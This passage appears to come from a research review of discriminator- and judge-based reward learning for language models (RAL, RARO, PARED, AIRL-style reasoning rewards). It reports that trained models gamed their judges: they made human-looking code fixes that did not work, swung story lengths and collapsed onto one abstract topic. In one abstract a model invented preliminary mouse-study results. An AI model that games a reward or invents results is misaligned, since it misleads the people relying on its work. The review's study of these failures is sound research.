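A larger judge helped on every task. RAL's lead over the checker in the first two rows is within the margin of error, and RAL also trained for longer. On the third task, RAL clearly beat the checker, though plain fine-tuning did better than both. RAL perhaps led the checker there because a checker gives no guidance when all the attempts at a question fail, while the judge can still rate some above others.

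The judge's instructions also stated part of the goal, so RAL did not have to infer it from the answers alone. For multiplication, the instructions described the reference as an exact product, and for Countdown, they listed the rules.

A separate experiment shows why the judge has to keep learning. The policy had to write a research abstract, and all the reference abstracts were biomedical, though its instructions didn't mention this. When the judge was frozen but was given the field and a real abstract for comparison, the policy wrote about microplastics in Pacific oysters in 125 of its last 128 abstracts. When the judge trained alongside the policy, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed varied.

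### Style or purpose

A discriminator learns whatever distinguishes two sets of answers, which may be the writers' goals or only their style. In the bug-fixing experiment, which separates the two most directly, Damani and colleagues removed the tests and kept only the discriminator. The model still learned to make small, human-looking changes, but its programs were no more likely to work. The size of a change is easy to see, but judging whether it works requires following the program's logic.

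The result was similar for stories. When the discriminator received the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. Training was steadier when the discriminator instead received a summary of each story's plot, style and tone.

In multiplication, by contrast, the answer is a bare number with almost no style to copy. Bou and colleagues found that their judge's scores fell as errors grew, so the judge was tracking correctness. They suggest that once the policy has matched the superficial features, the judge has to find deeper differences, as far as its ability allows.

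The discriminator alone barely improved accuracy in Damani and colleagues' version of Countdown, but RAL did very well in its own version. RAL used larger judges and also gave them the rules and a simplified view of each answer, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

Another useful test is ranking answers from a single model, because they share a style. RARO's critic does well on this test in mathematics. When the critic picked the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament, the larger model's accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. PARED's discriminator was good at telling GPT-5.1's answers from another model's, but when it chose among 16 of the other model's answers, its pick beat a random one only 58.2 per cent of the time. Wiliński and colleagues think this is partly because the 16 answers were so alike.

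RAL's hardest task shows that a model can imitate a text convincingly without serving the text's purpose. The model received only the title of a real grant proposal and had to write the abstract. Biomedical researchers shown both abstracts misidentified the real one as the model's 55 per cent of the time, up from 44 per cent before training. One of the successful abstracts reports that a new treatment outperformed a leading drug candidate in preliminary mouse studies, but the model had done no such studies. Applicants include preliminary results to show that a project is likely to work, but a judge that sees only text can't distinguish real results from invented ones. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the model and the judge.

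### Making style useless as a clue

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) use demonstrations that include the expert's written reasoning. They argue that if every expert example is positive and every model example negative, the discriminator learns to tell them apart by style. They therefore add the model's own reasoning to the positive examples whenever it reaches the expert's answer, and add to the negative examples expert reasoning into which they have inserted errors.

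Their discriminator can use the AIRL reward to score the reasoning at every token, every 15 tokens or only at the end. More frequent scoring made training harder. On school mathematics problems with human solutions, one model reached 85.8 per cent accuracy with a single score at the end, 78.8 per cent with a score every 15 tokens and 38.4 per cent with a score for every token. Fine-tuning reached 70.1 per cent.

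The best of the three versions beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, though choosing the best version after the test favours the method. Using the learned reward to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, and using it to find the faulty step in a piece of reasoning was up to 86.1 per cent accurate.

Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as free of external checkers, but it compares the model's final answer with the expert's, which is a simple check. This comparison works for a sum or a multiple-choice question. But two good poems on the same subject will almost never match, so the method would treat nearly every poem the model wrote as a failure.
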